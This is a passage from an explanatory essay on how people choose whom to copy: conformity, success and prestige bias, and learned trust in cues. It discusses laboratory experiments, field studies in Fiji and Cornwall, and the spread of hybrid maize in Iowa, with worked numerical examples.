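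The evolutionary models mostly treat a copying rule as something a person inherits. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose that people learn from experience which cues to trust. In their model, a person judges an option by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. After choosing, she adjusts each weight:

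new weight = old weight + α × (reward − expected reward) × feature.

Suppose 80 per cent of others choose one of two options. The model scores popularity relative to an even split, so the popular option has a feature value of 0.3 and the other −0.3. A person starts with a weight of zero on popularity, and her speed of learning, α, is 0.2. If she chooses the popular option and receives a reward of 1, her weight rises by 0.2 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.06. If she receives the same reward from the unpopular option instead, her weight falls to −0.06 and she begins to favour the less popular option.

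The researchers tested the idea in six online experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, participants chose fifty times between two colours, one of which paid off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. They also saw computer-generated choices presented as those of 100 earlier participants. Some participants saw a majority that favoured the better colour, and the rest saw one that favoured the worse. Everyone then chose between two new colours. On the first choice, 92 per cent of those who had seen a reliable majority followed the new majority, compared with 30 per cent of those who had seen an unreliable one.

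A similar difference appeared when participants saw other people's payoffs instead of their choices. In another experiment, the second task was to estimate the number of animals on a screen. People who had learned to trust the majority moved a median of 36 per cent of the way towards another person's estimate, compared with 27 per cent for the others. Trust learned in one task therefore carried over to a different kind of task, though the effect was much smaller.

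None of these experiments varied how quickly the environment changed. Schultner and colleagues did so in simulations where 100 learners started with no preference for any social cue. The researchers tested four cues separately: what most people chose, a demonstrator's age, a demonstrator's accumulated success and the payoff others got from an option.

| Cue | Weight when the environment changes more often | Weight when people move between groups more often |
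|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice | Falls, often below zero when change is very frequent | Rises |
| Age | Falls | Falls |
| Accumulated success | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Payoff from the option | Rises | Rises |

The contrast in the first row is consistent with the results of Nakahashi and colleagues, although the learners here acquire their preferences within a lifetime. The last two rows show why separating success bias from payoff bias is useful. A long record of success comes partly from conditions that no longer exist, whereas a recent payoff reflects current conditions.

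Frequent change weakens conformity in some evolutionary models but not in others. Kendal and colleagues cite two analyses from 2007 in which selection favoured weaker conformity as the environment became more stable, contrary to Henrich and Boyd. One possible reason is that conformity competes with random copying in those models. When the environment is so stable that nearly everyone is right, copying anyone works almost as well. Schultner and colleagues' simulations don't include this competition, so the weight given to the majority reflects how well the majority predicts rewards.

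The learning rule also needs prompt feedback, which both the experiments and the simulations provide. Schultner and colleagues suggest a way to extend the rule to delayed rewards but do not test that extension. Because the harm from the short manioc recipe appears late, a cook who tried it while most of her neighbours used the long one would learn to trust the majority less, even though the majority was right.

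### What people do after a change or a move

Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020), in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, compared change over time with differences between places. In their preregistered experiment, 237 mostly German participants made repeated choices in groups whose membership changed and whose members differed in experience. Sometimes participants moved to a group where a different option might be best, and sometimes the best option changed over time.

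As the models predict, participants relied more on social learning, including conformity, after moving than after the environment had changed. After both kinds of change they gave more weight to experienced group members. This makes sense for a migrant, because long-standing members know the place, but it is harder to justify after a change that has made everyone's knowledge obsolete. In the evolutionary simulations in *When does selection favor learning from the old?* (2022), frequent change over time favoured copying the young, unless it was so frequent that most people had to learn for themselves.

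## Whom do people copy in the laboratory when payoffs are hard to see?

Deffner and colleagues' experiment uses the microsociety method, in which a few people sit at computers and repeatedly choose between options whose payoffs depend partly on luck. Between choices, they can look at facts about one another, such as what each person chose or earned. The experimenter decides which facts to show but doesn't need to deceive anyone, because the facts come from the participants' own choices.

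The researcher knows which option was better and what each person could see before choosing. To find out how people learn, the researcher writes each possible copying rule as a formula for the probability of each choice. The best rule is the one that makes the participants' actual choices most probable, after a penalty for each adjustable number in the formula.

The method leaves out much of what makes manioc processing difficult. The stakes are a few dollars, and results arrive within seconds. Participants know that one option is better and that a few trials will probably reveal it, whereas a cook who boils her manioc and feels well has no reason to think there is anything left to discover.

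### Wheat or potatoes

*Applying evolutionary models to the laboratory study of social learning* (McElreath, Lubell and colleagues, 2005) used an early version of the method in which participants could not see one another's payoffs, so it could not test for payoff bias. *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory* (McElreath, Bell and colleagues, 2008) let participants see those payoffs.

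In the 2008 game, 163 students at the University of California, Davis, in groups of four to seven, planted wheat or potatoes on four farms in turn, for fifteen seasons each. The better crop yielded 13 units on average and the other 10, and which crop was better could change from one farm to the next. After the first season on each farm, participants could move the mouse over boxes on the screen to see what each neighbour had planted and harvested in the previous season.

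The payoffs were not very hard to see. On two of the farms, yields varied so little that comparing one wheat harvest with one potato harvest would almost always reveal the better crop. On the other two, the same comparison would do so about 86 per cent of the time. Participants improved more between the first and second seasons than in all the seasons that followed. They looked at fewer neighbours over time, but on average still looked at more than half.

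McElreath and colleagues had already worked out which copying rule should do best. In their model, a learner observes three people and chooses between two options, each of which pays either a fixed amount or nothing. In the table, the better option pays three times in four and the worse one once in four.

| Rule | Chance of adopting the better option if 30% of people use it | If 70% use it |
|---|---|---|
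| Copy one person at random | 30% | 70% |
| Follow the majority | 22% | 78% |
| Choose the option with the higher average payoff | 52% | 85% |
| Compare payoffs, and follow the majority if they tie | 51% | 87% |

Comparing payoffs helps most when the better option is still rare, because following the majority is then usually a mistake. Breaking ties by copying the majority helps once the better option is common. In the simulations, one of the two payoff-based rules did best under most conditions. The rule with the tie-break did better when the environment was fairly stable, as it was in the farming game.

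The researchers then compared five rules with the participants' choices. Most participants seemed to combine payoffs and popularity in much the way the theory predicted. In the rule that describes this, part of each choice comes from the person's own experience and part from the neighbours. Popularity accounts for a share Y of the neighbours' influence, where

Y = 2 ÷ (1 + exp(δd²)).

Here d is the difference between the group's average yields for the two crops, and δ is how quickly a person stops relying on popularity as that difference grows. If δ is 1, popularity accounts for all of the neighbours' influence when the averages are equal, 54 per cent when they differ by one unit and 4 per cent when they differ by two.

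This is good evidence that people prefer visible payoffs to popularity and use popularity when payoffs don't show which option is better. However, the comparison included no rule for copying the most successful neighbour, so we can't tell whether participants were comparing crops or people. The two methods usually lead to the same choice when there are only a few neighbours and luck has a modest effect on payoffs.

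In *Strong conformity requires a greater proportion of asocial learning*, Grove also found that copying the best individual did better than copying the majority, in 97.43 per cent of 7,938 simulated combinations of conditions. But each simulated individual's success depended only on how well its behaviour suited the environment and on how much it learned for itself. The best individual was never just lucky, so the result is weak evidence about whom to copy when payoffs are noisy.

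### When only the choices are visible

In *Conformists and mavericks*, Efferson, Lalive and colleagues studied people in Zurich who could see no payoffs. Seventy students chose between red and blue in six blocks of 25 rounds. In each block one colour paid about 38 units on average and the other about 30, but payoffs varied so much by chance that a single comparison would identify the better colour only about 68 per cent of the time.

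In each session, five participants learned individually, seeing their own payoffs but nothing about anyone else. Another six or seven, the social learners, saw how many of those five had chosen each colour, but did not learn their own earnings until the end. At first, the individual learners chose each colour about equally often. Over a block, the share choosing the better colour rose by about 30 percentage points, so their majority choice became a useful guide.

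Of the 40 social learners, 28 later said that they had tended to follow the majority. The choices of these 28 fitted the standard model of conformist transmission, with a conformity strength D of 0.38. The fitted model gives them a 75 per cent chance of choosing red when three of the five individual learners chose red, and an 88 per cent chance when four did. Both figures are higher than the majority's share, as conformist transmission requires.

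The other twelve, the "mavericks" of the title, hardly responded to the majority. The model gives them a D of −0.48, which would normally mean that they tended to favour the minority, but Efferson and colleagues note that the model fits these people poorly, so the number shouldn't be taken literally. The best statistical model gave each participant a separate value of D, and these values did not fall into two clear groups.

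Efferson and colleagues wanted to separate this disproportionate response from the conformity that Solomon Asch made famous in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after actors had all given the same wrong answer. Dubois (2026) recounts in *The illusion of conformity* that people working alone were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, but over a third of those facing a unanimous group gave its wrong answer.

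Asch's result shows strong social influence, but it is not evidence of conformist transmission. In his largest groups, fifteen of the sixteen people present were actors giving the wrong answer. Someone who copied answers in proportion to how common they were would have given the wrong one 94 per cent of the time, far more often than Asch's participants did. Efferson and colleagues don't conclude that these participants were anticonformists either, because the participants could see the right answer for themselves. The experiment can't separate their response to the group from their confidence in what they saw.

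### Arrowheads and rotated shapes

When people choose between two colours, copying gains them little beyond a quicker answer. In 2008, Alex Mesoudi and Michael O'Brien gave people a richer task, designing virtual arrowheads. Participants set features such as length, width and thickness, tested their designs in a simulated hunt and tried to improve their scores. Those who could copy successful members of their group did better than those who worked alone.

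Mesoudi's later work traced this advantage to how the features combined. Suppose the best small arrowhead scores 600, the best large one scores 1,000, and everything in between scores 400. A designer who starts with small arrowheads and changes them gradually will stop at 600, because every further step lowers the score. She can skip the designs in between by copying a neighbour's large arrowhead. Copying helps much less if there is only one best design and every step towards it raises the score.

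In 2011 Mesoudi let participants choose between several ways of copying. Most combined individual learning with copying the most successful member of their group, and they rarely followed the majority or copied at random. A minority copied the best performer on more than half of their turns, and this minority accounted for most of the benefit of copying. The others could have scored higher by copying more often. But the frequent copiers were also better than average at learning on their own, so copying may not explain all of their lead.

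Morgan and colleagues (2012) examined when people turn to others at all. In one of their tasks, participants judged whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles. *Social Learning Strategies*, a review by Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, reports that people used social information more on harder trials and when they felt less confident. They followed the majority when the demonstrators largely agreed. Morgan and colleagues found evidence of nine such influences operating at once, and copying when unsure improved people's performance.

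Other influences, such as a learner's confidence, can hide conformity. Suppose eight of ten demonstrators say that two shapes match. Among learners who at first disagreed, the unsure ones switch 95 per cent of the time and the confident ones 5 per cent. If there are equal numbers of each, half of these learners adopt the majority's answer, which is less than the 80 per cent of demonstrators who gave it. The group therefore seems to resist the majority, although its unsure members conform strongly. According to Kendal and colleagues, the conformist pattern in the real data appeared only after the researchers statistically controlled for other influences.

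### Two experiments on prestige

In Atkisson and colleagues' 2012 arrowhead experiment, people relied on fictitious viewing times about as much as on real scores when choosing whom to copy, a result that Henrich and Gil-White's theory does not easily explain.

*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory with an online quiz, and the participants behaved more as the theory predicts. The experiment began with 269 people in 30 groups, and 225 finished. They answered 100 questions on geography, weights, languages and art, each with two possible answers. On any question they could choose "Ask Someone Else" and use another player's answer. Nobody learned during the quiz which answers were right.

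The researchers defined prestige as the number of times others had copied a player in the first 40 questions. In two of the three conditions, players who asked for help during those questions saw other players' scores. In the control condition, they saw only random player numbers, so the number of times a player was copied gave no information about that player's score. For the last 60 questions, players who asked for help had to choose between two kinds of information before picking someone to copy. The table's percentages for choosing copying counts are converted from the researchers' statistical estimates, with 89 per cent intervals in brackets.

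| Condition | Seen in round one | Choice in round two | Chance of choosing copying counts | Questions copied in round two | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Player numbers | Player numbers or copying counts | 83% (45–97%) | 9% | 66.9% |
| Prestige | Scores | Player numbers or copying counts | 96% (79–99%) | 13.5% | 69.7% |
| Success | Scores | Scores or copying counts | 3% (0.4–14%) | 15% | 69.5% |

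Brand and colleagues conclude that people relied on prestige only when it reflected success and no scores were available. The condition about scores has strong support, because players who could see scores almost always chose them.

The evidence for the first half is weaker. Players in the control condition also leaned towards copying counts, although the counts were meaningless. That estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with either no preference or a strong one. The intervals for the control and prestige conditions overlap widely, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that people treated informative and meaningless counts differently.

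The two experiments may have produced different results partly because participants saw the cues in a different order. Atkisson's participants saw viewing times well before they saw scores, whereas Brand's players in the success condition had scores available for 40 questions before they saw any copying counts. Both groups may have kept using the cue they already knew. Habit can't explain everything, because players in the control condition had seen only player numbers in the first round and did not prefer them in the second.

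The participants also had different reasons to trust the prestige cue. Brand's players had just played the round that produced the copying counts, so they could work out what the counts meant. Atkisson's participants did not know that the viewing times were fictitious, and a design that others have studied for a long time might well be good. It was therefore reasonable for them to give viewing times some weight, but they were wrong to rely on viewing times as much as on scores.

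Brand's players had to choose one kind of information each time they asked for help. Someone who trusted scores only slightly more than the number of times a player had been copied might have picked scores every time. The design shows which cue people prefer, but not how much weight they would give each if they saw both.

Brand and colleagues ran two earlier versions of the study. In the first, the supposedly irrelevant cue was a player's favourite hobby, and people chose it as often as prestige. Some hobbies went with better quiz scores, though the players had no way of knowing this. In the second, a pattern-guessing game in Finland, people used prestige least when they could see others' success for free. When they had to pay for that information, they used prestige as much as when prestige was the only cue.

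Better information hardly improved the scores, but copying may still have helped. Suppose a player would get 67 per cent of questions right on her own and can copy someone who gets 80 per cent right. If she copies on 13.5 per cent of questions, her score rises by 0.135 × 13, or about 1.8 percentage points. The experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size reliably.

The control condition also shows that skill can go unnoticed. The three best players in the experiment, who each scored over 90 per cent, happened to be in that condition, and other players copied them only two, three and five times. In the other two conditions, 16 of the 20 groups had someone whom others copied more than ten times, compared with 2 of the 10 control groups. Prestige formed where people could see success, as the theory requires. Brand and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show whether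 prestige would work for practices so opaque that nobody can recognise success.

### Why people copy too little

People in these experiments often copy less than would benefit them. Of the 225 people who finished Brand's quiz, 155 copied on fewer than ten questions, apparently including 68 who never copied. Only 19 copied on more than half. When scores were available in the first round, people who copied more did better. Brand and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar findings, including a 2005 paper by McElreath's group and a 2012 paper by Morgan's group.

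The Zurich experiment provides cleaner evidence because other people's choices were the only information its social learners had. If each of the five individual learners is right 75 per cent of the time, which is plausible late in a block, a social learner who always followed the majority would be right 90 per cent of the time, and one who ignored it would be right half the time. The 28 who said they followed the majority would be right about 81 per cent of the time under their fitted rule, so even they could have earned more by conforming more strongly.

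Mesoudi suggested that copying may be limited because it becomes less valuable as more people do it. If everyone waits to copy a good arrowhead, nobody designs one. This reasoning, which underlies Rogers's paradox, could explain limited copying in groups whose members both invent and copy. It can't explain the Zurich result, because the individual learners there were a separate group, and the quality of their choices didn't depend on how many social learners copied them.

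Embarrassment may have discouraged copying in Brand's quiz. An early version used the word "copy", and players' comments suggested that it reminded them of cheating in a test. The researchers changed the button to "Ask Someone Else", but people may still have felt that they should answer a quiz alone. Social learners in Zurich had less reason to feel this way, since they had no evidence of their own.

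Weak incentives probably contributed too. Brand's players received $10 for taking part and another $20 if they scored above 85 per cent, which only 16 of them did. A player on course for 67 per cent earned nothing extra by reaching 75. In Zurich, choosing the better colour earned an average of eight units more, or about 0.05 Swiss francs. Some participants may have valued variety or deciding for themselves more than that. Even the conformists there sometimes chose a colour that none of the five individual learners had picked.

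People may also copy too rarely because they overrate their own knowledge. The participants in Morgan's study sensibly copied others when they felt unsure, but the same rule would lead an overconfident person to copy too little. An experiment could test this by telling people how often their own answers were right. If they then copied more, overconfidence would be a likely cause.

The farming game suggests that people don't avoid social information in general. Participants could see a neighbour's harvest just by moving the mouse, and they kept looking long after they had learned most of what they needed. They also still made the final decision themselves. In Brand's quiz, participants who asked someone else had to give up their own answer to that question, which may be harder to accept than looking at a neighbour's results.

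### When people seem to copy but don't

Experimenters can also find conformity where nobody has copied anyone. Dubois built a simulation of animals that search for food in groups of 5 to 20. Each animal starts with a random level of exploration between 0 and 1. It then tries exploring slightly more and slightly less, and keeps whichever level pays best. Its payoff is

food obtained − cost of exploring − (cost of escaping a predator × chance that the predator finds the group × chance that it attacks this animal).

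Animals that explore more than the others get more food, but predators are more likely to attack an animal that behaves differently from its group. How much an animal benefits from exploring therefore depends on what the others do, even though no animal copies another or checks which behaviour is most common.

Dubois ran 100 groups under each of 972 sets of conditions. When animals could change their behaviour freely, about 95 per cent of groups settled on a shared level of exploration. In 28 per cent of groups, this level was close to the group's original average. An observer who tested the animals alone and then together might conclude that they had conformed to the group. Dubois calls this "pseudo-conformity". It was most common where predators were a serious danger and escaping them used a lot of energy.

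Some of these cases are coincidences, as Dubois acknowledges. The simulation counts a group as pseudo-conforming if it settles within 0.05 of its original average. If food and danger made 0.5 the best level for every group, whatever its members were like at the start, about 30 per cent of groups of five and 56 per cent of groups of twenty would still count, because their random starting levels would happen to average within 0.05 of 0.5. The 28 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often pressure to resemble one's companions produced the match.

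The simulation concerns animals under attack, but a similar mistake is possible with the farming game. Suppose wheat and potatoes are each the better crop on half of the farms. Everyone learns without looking at their neighbours and eventually plants the better crop 90 per cent of the time. A researcher picks out the seasons in which three of a participant's four neighbours planted wheat. Wheat is almost certainly the better crop on those farms, so the participant plants it 89 per cent of the time. This is well above the 75 per cent of neighbours who planted wheat, so it looks just like conformist transmission.

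McElreath and colleagues reduce this risk by including individual learning in every rule they test and by recording which neighbours each person looked at. Their conclusions still depend on how accurately their formula describes individual learning. If people learn from their own harvests faster than the formula allows, some of that learning could be mistaken for copying. The Zurich experiment avoids this problem because its social learners never saw a payoff while they were choosing, so only the other group's choices could guide them to the better colour.

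## Does prestige carry over to subjects in which the admired person has no competence?

In the laboratory games described so far, people earned prestige at the same task on which others then copied them. Outside the laboratory, people also take advice on other subjects from those they admire, as when fans follow a sports star's views on medicine. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that Henrich and Gil-White's 2001 paper on their theory of prestige describes prestige as specific to a domain in one passage, but in another calls prestigious people influential beyond their own field.

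### Why copy the whole person?

Suppose a young man wants to hunt as well as the best hunter in his village. The hunter has ten habits that nobody else has, such as going to bed early, cutting his bow from an unusual wood and wearing a charm. One of the ten makes him a better hunter, but no one knows which. If better hunting brings a benefit of 10 and adopting each habit subtracts 0.5, copying all ten brings a net gain of 5. Copying one at random brings an average gain of only 0.5, because nine times out of ten it is the wrong one. Henrich and Gil-White argue that natural selection therefore favoured copying admired people broadly, even though the copier picks up some useless or harmful habits.

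The argument weakens if the habits are burdensome, or if the hunter owes his success to something nobody can copy. If the burden of each habit is 1, copying all ten gains nothing. If it is 0.5, the young man loses 5 if the hunter was born with exceptional eyesight, so copying everything is worthwhile only if there is a better than even chance that one of the habits explains the hunter's success.

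This explains why someone who wants to hunt might copy a hunter's bedtime, but not why anyone would ask him about manioc. People who copy an admired person indiscriminately may pick up his opinions along with his habits. His views on manioc would then spread as a by-product, whether or not he knew anything about it.

A learner has a better reason to consult an admired hunter about another subject if good hunters tend to be good at that subject too. Henrich and Gil-White suggest that some lessons transfer, such as the emotional control that a martial art teaches. Jiménez and Mesoudi add that general traits such as intelligence and perseverance may bring success in several fields. They mention Arnold Schwarzenegger, who succeeded in bodybuilding, film and politics, but acknowledge that fame may have helped him in his later careers.

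How good this reason is depends on the correlation between the two skills, r, which can range from −1 to 1. If both skills follow a bell curve, then

expected skill in the second subject = r × skill in the first,

where both skills are in standard deviations above the average. The best of a hundred hunters is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between hunting and cooking is 0.4, he should be about 1 standard deviation above average as a cook, which is better than about 84 per cent of the village. If the correlation is zero, he is no better a guide than someone picked at random. If it is −0.2, perhaps because keen hunters seldom cook, he is likely to be worse.

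### A quiz with four subjects

Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, examined which kind of prestige people rely on when they have a choice. They reused the 2020 online quiz, which covered geography, weights, languages and art. Participants took it in groups of about ten, and 332 of the 397 who started finished it.

For the first 60 questions, players who asked for help saw the others' scores on the current topic. For the last 40, they had to choose between two kinds of information before picking someone to copy. Most of this information again showed how often each player had been copied in the first part of the quiz, either on the current topic, on all four topics together, or on one other topic that the computer picked at random. As before, the percentages for players' choices are converted estimates with 89 per cent intervals.

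| Copying counts on offer | What players preferred | Chance of choosing it | Questions on which players asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic or another topic | Same topic | 95% (92–98%) | 18% |
| All topics or another topic | All topics | 92% (87–96%) | 14% |
| Same topic or all topics | Same topic | 94% (90–97%) | 20% |
| Another topic, or random player numbers instead | Another topic | 89% (79–95%) | 7% |

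Players therefore did use prestige from an unrelated topic, but only when the alternative was a meaningless number.

This was a sensible use of a weak cue. In the researchers' earlier quiz, a player's scores in the two rounds correlated at 0.55 to 0.78 within the same topic and 0.24 to 0.6 between different topics. In the new sample, the correlations were 0.47 to 0.71 within a topic (averaging just under 0.6) and 0.29 to 0.55 between topics (averaging about 0.44). The best of ten players is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average. By the formula above, the best player on a topic should be about 0.9 standard deviations above average on later questions about that topic and about 0.7 on questions about a different one. Players who had to choose whom to copy based on another topic would therefore still get about three quarters of the advantage, as long as the copying counts closely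 reflected scores. They probably did, because players who asked for help in the first part chose the highest scorer available about 96 per cent of the time.

The players' preference for same-topic counts over all-topic counts is harder to justify. A player's overall score in the first round predicted later scores on a topic about as well as their first-round score on that topic did. The overall score was a slightly better predictor for geography and languages, probably because it covered 60 questions instead of 15. Brand and colleagues suggest people may pay too little attention to how much information a cue contains. The players could not calculate these correlations, so they must have relied on a general belief that knowledge is specialised.

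Players who had only another topic's counts or random numbers to guide them asked for help on 7 per cent of questions, compared with 14 to 20 per cent in the other conditions. This suggests that most of them preferred their own judgment to prestige from another topic. However, the researchers ran that condition later, with new players, who may have differed in other ways. Subtracting second-round scores from total scores suggests that these players got about 65 per cent of the first-round questions right, compared with about 74 or 75 per cent for the others, although everyone had the same first round. The difference in copying may therefore be partly due to differences between the players.

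The quiz also makes carry-over look safer than it often is, because all four topics test general knowledge and a well-educated player has an advantage in each. The correlation between acting ability and knowledge of vaccines could be far lower than 0.44, and the experiment doesn't show how players would respond if the correlation were zero.

### What three-year-olds do

Young children seem to make a similar distinction, although they have had much less time to learn which skills go together. In *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) showed 23 three- and four-year-olds a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways. Two bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored the other. The children then saw each adult alone use a new toy, choose a drink or name an unfamiliar object, and made their own choices.

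The adult whom the bystanders had watched had 8 times the odds of being the one a child copied on the new toy. She had 4 times the odds for food and drink, which suggests that prestige carried over from toys to food. However, the sample was tiny, and the 95 per cent interval for food and drink ran from about 1, which means no effect, to 16. There was no sign of prestige bias for the names of objects.

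The second study tested carry-over directly with 48 children. Some saw bystanders watch a woman using objects such as crayons, and others saw them watch a woman eating and drinking. Every child then took two tests with objects and two with food or drink. Guessing would have led children to copy the woman the bystanders had watched 50 per cent of the time. They copied her 69 per cent of the time when the test matched what she had been doing, but only 52 per cent when it didn't.

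Chudek and colleagues argue that the bystanders did more than make one woman more memorable, because if that were all, children would have copied her in both kinds of test. The children are also very unlikely to have chosen whom to copy by reasoning about whom the bystanders watched. When asked whom the bystanders had been looking at, only 22 children named one of the women, and only 12 of those were right.

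There were only about 96 mismatched tests, so the true rate of copying could easily have been several percentage points higher than 52 per cent. The result therefore rules out a large carry-over but not a small one. The children were also choosing between two unfamiliar women, each of whom had shown what she preferred. Neither study shows whom children consult when nobody present has relevant experience.

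### Fishing, yams and medicine in Fiji

Adults who have known one another all their lives give more weight to success in other subjects. For *On the nature of cultural transmission networks* (2011), Henrich and Broesch asked villagers on Yasawa Island in 2006 who was best at fishing and at growing yams, and who knew most about medicinal plants. In 2008 they asked villagers whom they would go to for advice on each subject. The table shows how much believing that someone excelled multiplied the odds that a villager would go to that person.

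| The villager believed that this person | Advice on fishing | Advice on yams | Advice on medicinal plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| was among the best spear fishers | 9.9 | 2.4 | No clear effect |
| was among the best yam growers | 2.2 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| knew most about medicinal plants | Not tested | Not tested | 25 |

A reputation in another subject had a much smaller effect than one in the subject itself, but it still more than doubled the odds in three of the four comparisons. These estimates also allow for age, sex, family ties, living in the same village and how good the villager thought the person was at the subject itself.

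Villagers distinguished between kinds of prestige. Being good at fishing did not make anyone more likely to be asked for advice on medicinal plants. Schooling, which carries some general prestige on the island, counted heavily against a potential adviser. Someone with ten years of education was about 30 times less likely to be asked for advice on fishing than an otherwise similar person who had never been to school, and the effects for yams and plants were similar in size. Henrich and Broesch point out that children in school are not out fishing or planting. This resembles the negative correlation in the hunter example, and villagers seem to have recognised it.

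Henrich and Broesch suspect that villagers saw fishing and yam-growing as related because men do both, and yams and medicines as related because both involve valued plants. They call this explanation wild speculation.

A simpler explanation is that the survey, which was two years old, measured competence too crudely. It recorded only who was among the best, so a man who grew good but not outstanding yams might have received no nominations for yam growing. If he was also the best spear fisher and people asked him about yams, the analysis would attribute their choice to his fishing, though they may have chosen him because of what they had seen of his garden. Some of the apparent carry-over could therefore be ordinary success bias.

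The study also can't show whether people who followed a reputation from one subject to another got good advice. The villagers judged fishing skill accurately. Their combined ranking of the best fishers had a correlation of 0.84 with fishing efficiency, which the researchers calculated from the weights of more than 1,700 fish. But the researchers had no such measurements for yams or medicines, so nobody knows whether the best fishers knew more than average about yams.

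### Choosing a quiz champion in Cornwall

People may need very little direct evidence of competence before they stop relying on a reputation from elsewhere. In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, Brand and Mesoudi (2019) visited 30 established groups in Cornwall, including sports clubs, bands, chess clubs and volunteer groups. Five members of each group took a 40-question quiz alone and then spent ten minutes answering the same questions together. Each then voted secretly for a teammate to answer a bonus round on the group's behalf, with £500 for the best group. They then rated one another's prestige, dominance, likeability and influence on the group's answers.

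Prestige did not predict who won the vote. The groups tended to choose the members with the highest individual scores, although nobody had seen those scores. Presumably the ten minutes of discussion had let them work out who knew the answers. Prestige ratings were higher for people with formal positions, such as team captains, and for people others had said they would like to learn from. As The Psychologist notes, a member might have earned that respect by singing well or making board games, skills that are not much use in a quiz.

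In the discussion itself, however, members with high prestige ratings also had high ratings for influence on the group's answers, so they may have swayed the others on questions about which they knew no more than anyone else. But members made both ratings after the quiz, so they may instead have given higher prestige ratings to teammates who had just contributed a lot. A stronger test would collect prestige ratings before the quiz and record whether the group gave up correct answers when an admired member disagreed.

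### When is it a reasonable guess?

Whether it makes sense to consult someone admired for a different skill depends on who else is available. If the correlation between hunting and safe cooking is 0.15, the best hunter in a village of a hundred should be a little under 0.4 standard deviations above average as a cook. Asking him is better than asking someone at random, but a newcomer who could identify even a moderately good cook, at 0.5 standard deviations above average, should ask her instead. People in the 2021 quiz behaved much like this. They used prestige from another topic when they had nothing better and stopped once they had a better guide. The goal-directed learner that Chellappoo (2021) proposes as an alternative to an evolved prestige bias would do the same.

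The idea that people copy those they admire indiscriminately fits the evidence less well. It predicts some carry-over in the second study of children, and does not predict that Fijian villagers avoid educated advisers. The copy-everything argument may still apply within a domain, where the young man copies the hunter's bedtime in order to hunt better. None of these studies tested that, because they measured whether people would follow someone on a different subject, not how many of an expert's habits they would copy.

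People can still make serious mistakes if they misjudge how closely two subjects are related. Brand and colleagues suggest that someone unfamiliar with science may think a physicist and a biologist work in the same field, and so ask the biologist about physics. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they say, many scientists began following epidemiologists on Twitter, while people outside science may have thought any biologist was equally qualified. Knowing less about a subject increases a person's need for an adviser and also makes it harder for her to tell which reputations are relevant.

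Following celebrities' health advice is the standard example of deferring to admired people on subjects they don't know, but Jiménez and Mesoudi describe the evidence on celebrities' influence outside their own fields as anecdotal. A famous person's followers may like a post about a diet without changing what they eat, and those who do change may have wanted to anyway. In a 2018 experiment by Jiménez and others, anti-vaccination messages did not spread especially well overall, but they influenced people's decisions about vaccination particularly strongly when they came from a doctor. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, a reputation in the right general field can also do harm, because patients may assume that a medical degree makes someone reliable on every medical question.

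Jiménez and Mesoudi think copying admired people on many subjects was probably safer in small societies, where the same people are likely to be skilled at several things everyone needs to do. They cite a worry that young people in developing countries may now pay more attention to American singers and film stars than to nearby adults whose skills suit local conditions. Such a singer is exceptionally talented in one field and has usually never faced her distant admirers' problems. Even if singing ability were modestly correlated with good sense, that would be little reason to expect her advice to work where they live.

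They also predict that people will rely more on prestige from other subjects when success in the subject itself is hard to judge. The Fijian results offer little support for this. Cures are harder to judge than catches of fish, yet success with yams had nearly the same effect on both, multiplying the odds of being asked about plants by 2.5 and about fishing by 2.2. When choosing whom to ask about plants, villagers put most weight on who they thought knew about them, though they had little means of checking.

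A Fijian villager can learn over the years whether good fishers also grow good yams, since everyone sees the fish and the yams, but a manioc cook can't learn in the same way whether the best hunters or the most respected healers prepare safer food than other people. If she trusts one of them about manioc, she is guessing that success in hunting or respect as a healer goes with safer cooking, as well as guessing that the recipe works.

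## Do farmers who watch successful neighbours adopt better techniques?

Farming is a good place to test whether people copy the successful. A farmer who tries a new seed can weigh the harvest within a year, whereas a manioc cook may wait decades to find out whether her recipe is safe. Neighbours can see the farmer's field, and a researcher can work out his profit from his yield, costs and the market price. The stakes are also much higher than in the laboratory games in which students planted imaginary crops. Results are still noisy, because an Iowa farmer gets only one maize harvest a year, and the weather can spoil the harvest from a good method or make a bad one look good.

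### Hybrid maize in Iowa

In the 1920s American companies began selling hybrid maize, a cross between inbred lines. It usually yielded more than ordinary maize, but farmers had to buy fresh seed every year because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields much less. The sociologist Bryce Ryan and his assistant Neal Gross studied how it spread. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, Ryan assigned Gross to interview 300 farmers around Scranton and Grand Junction. *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross's paper, reports that nearly all Iowa farmers were using the seed little more than ten years after it emerged from the experimental stage in about 1927. Some had started at least ten years before others.

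Farmers recalled that salesmen had first told them about the seed but neighbours had persuaded them to try it. These memories are weak evidence because some of the decisions were many years old. In *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), Henrich instead looked for evidence of copying in the shape of the adoption curve. In Ryan and Gross's data, the new seed took nine years to reach 20 per cent of farmers and only six more to reach 99 per cent. The curve is a stretched S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. Most of the adoption curves in more than 3,000 studies of innovations have a similar shape.

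Henrich argues that people who learned only from their own trials would produce a different curve. Suppose each farmer plants a test patch every year and switches if the new seed does clearly better. If q is the share of farmers already using it, the share next year is

q' = P + Lq,

where P is the chance that a trial clearly favours the new seed and L is the chance that a trial is inconclusive. Growth is fastest in the first year, when the most people have yet to switch, and slows from then on.

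If people copy selectively, the new practice spreads when someone who lacks it meets someone who has it. The share next year is then

q' = q + Bq(1 − q),

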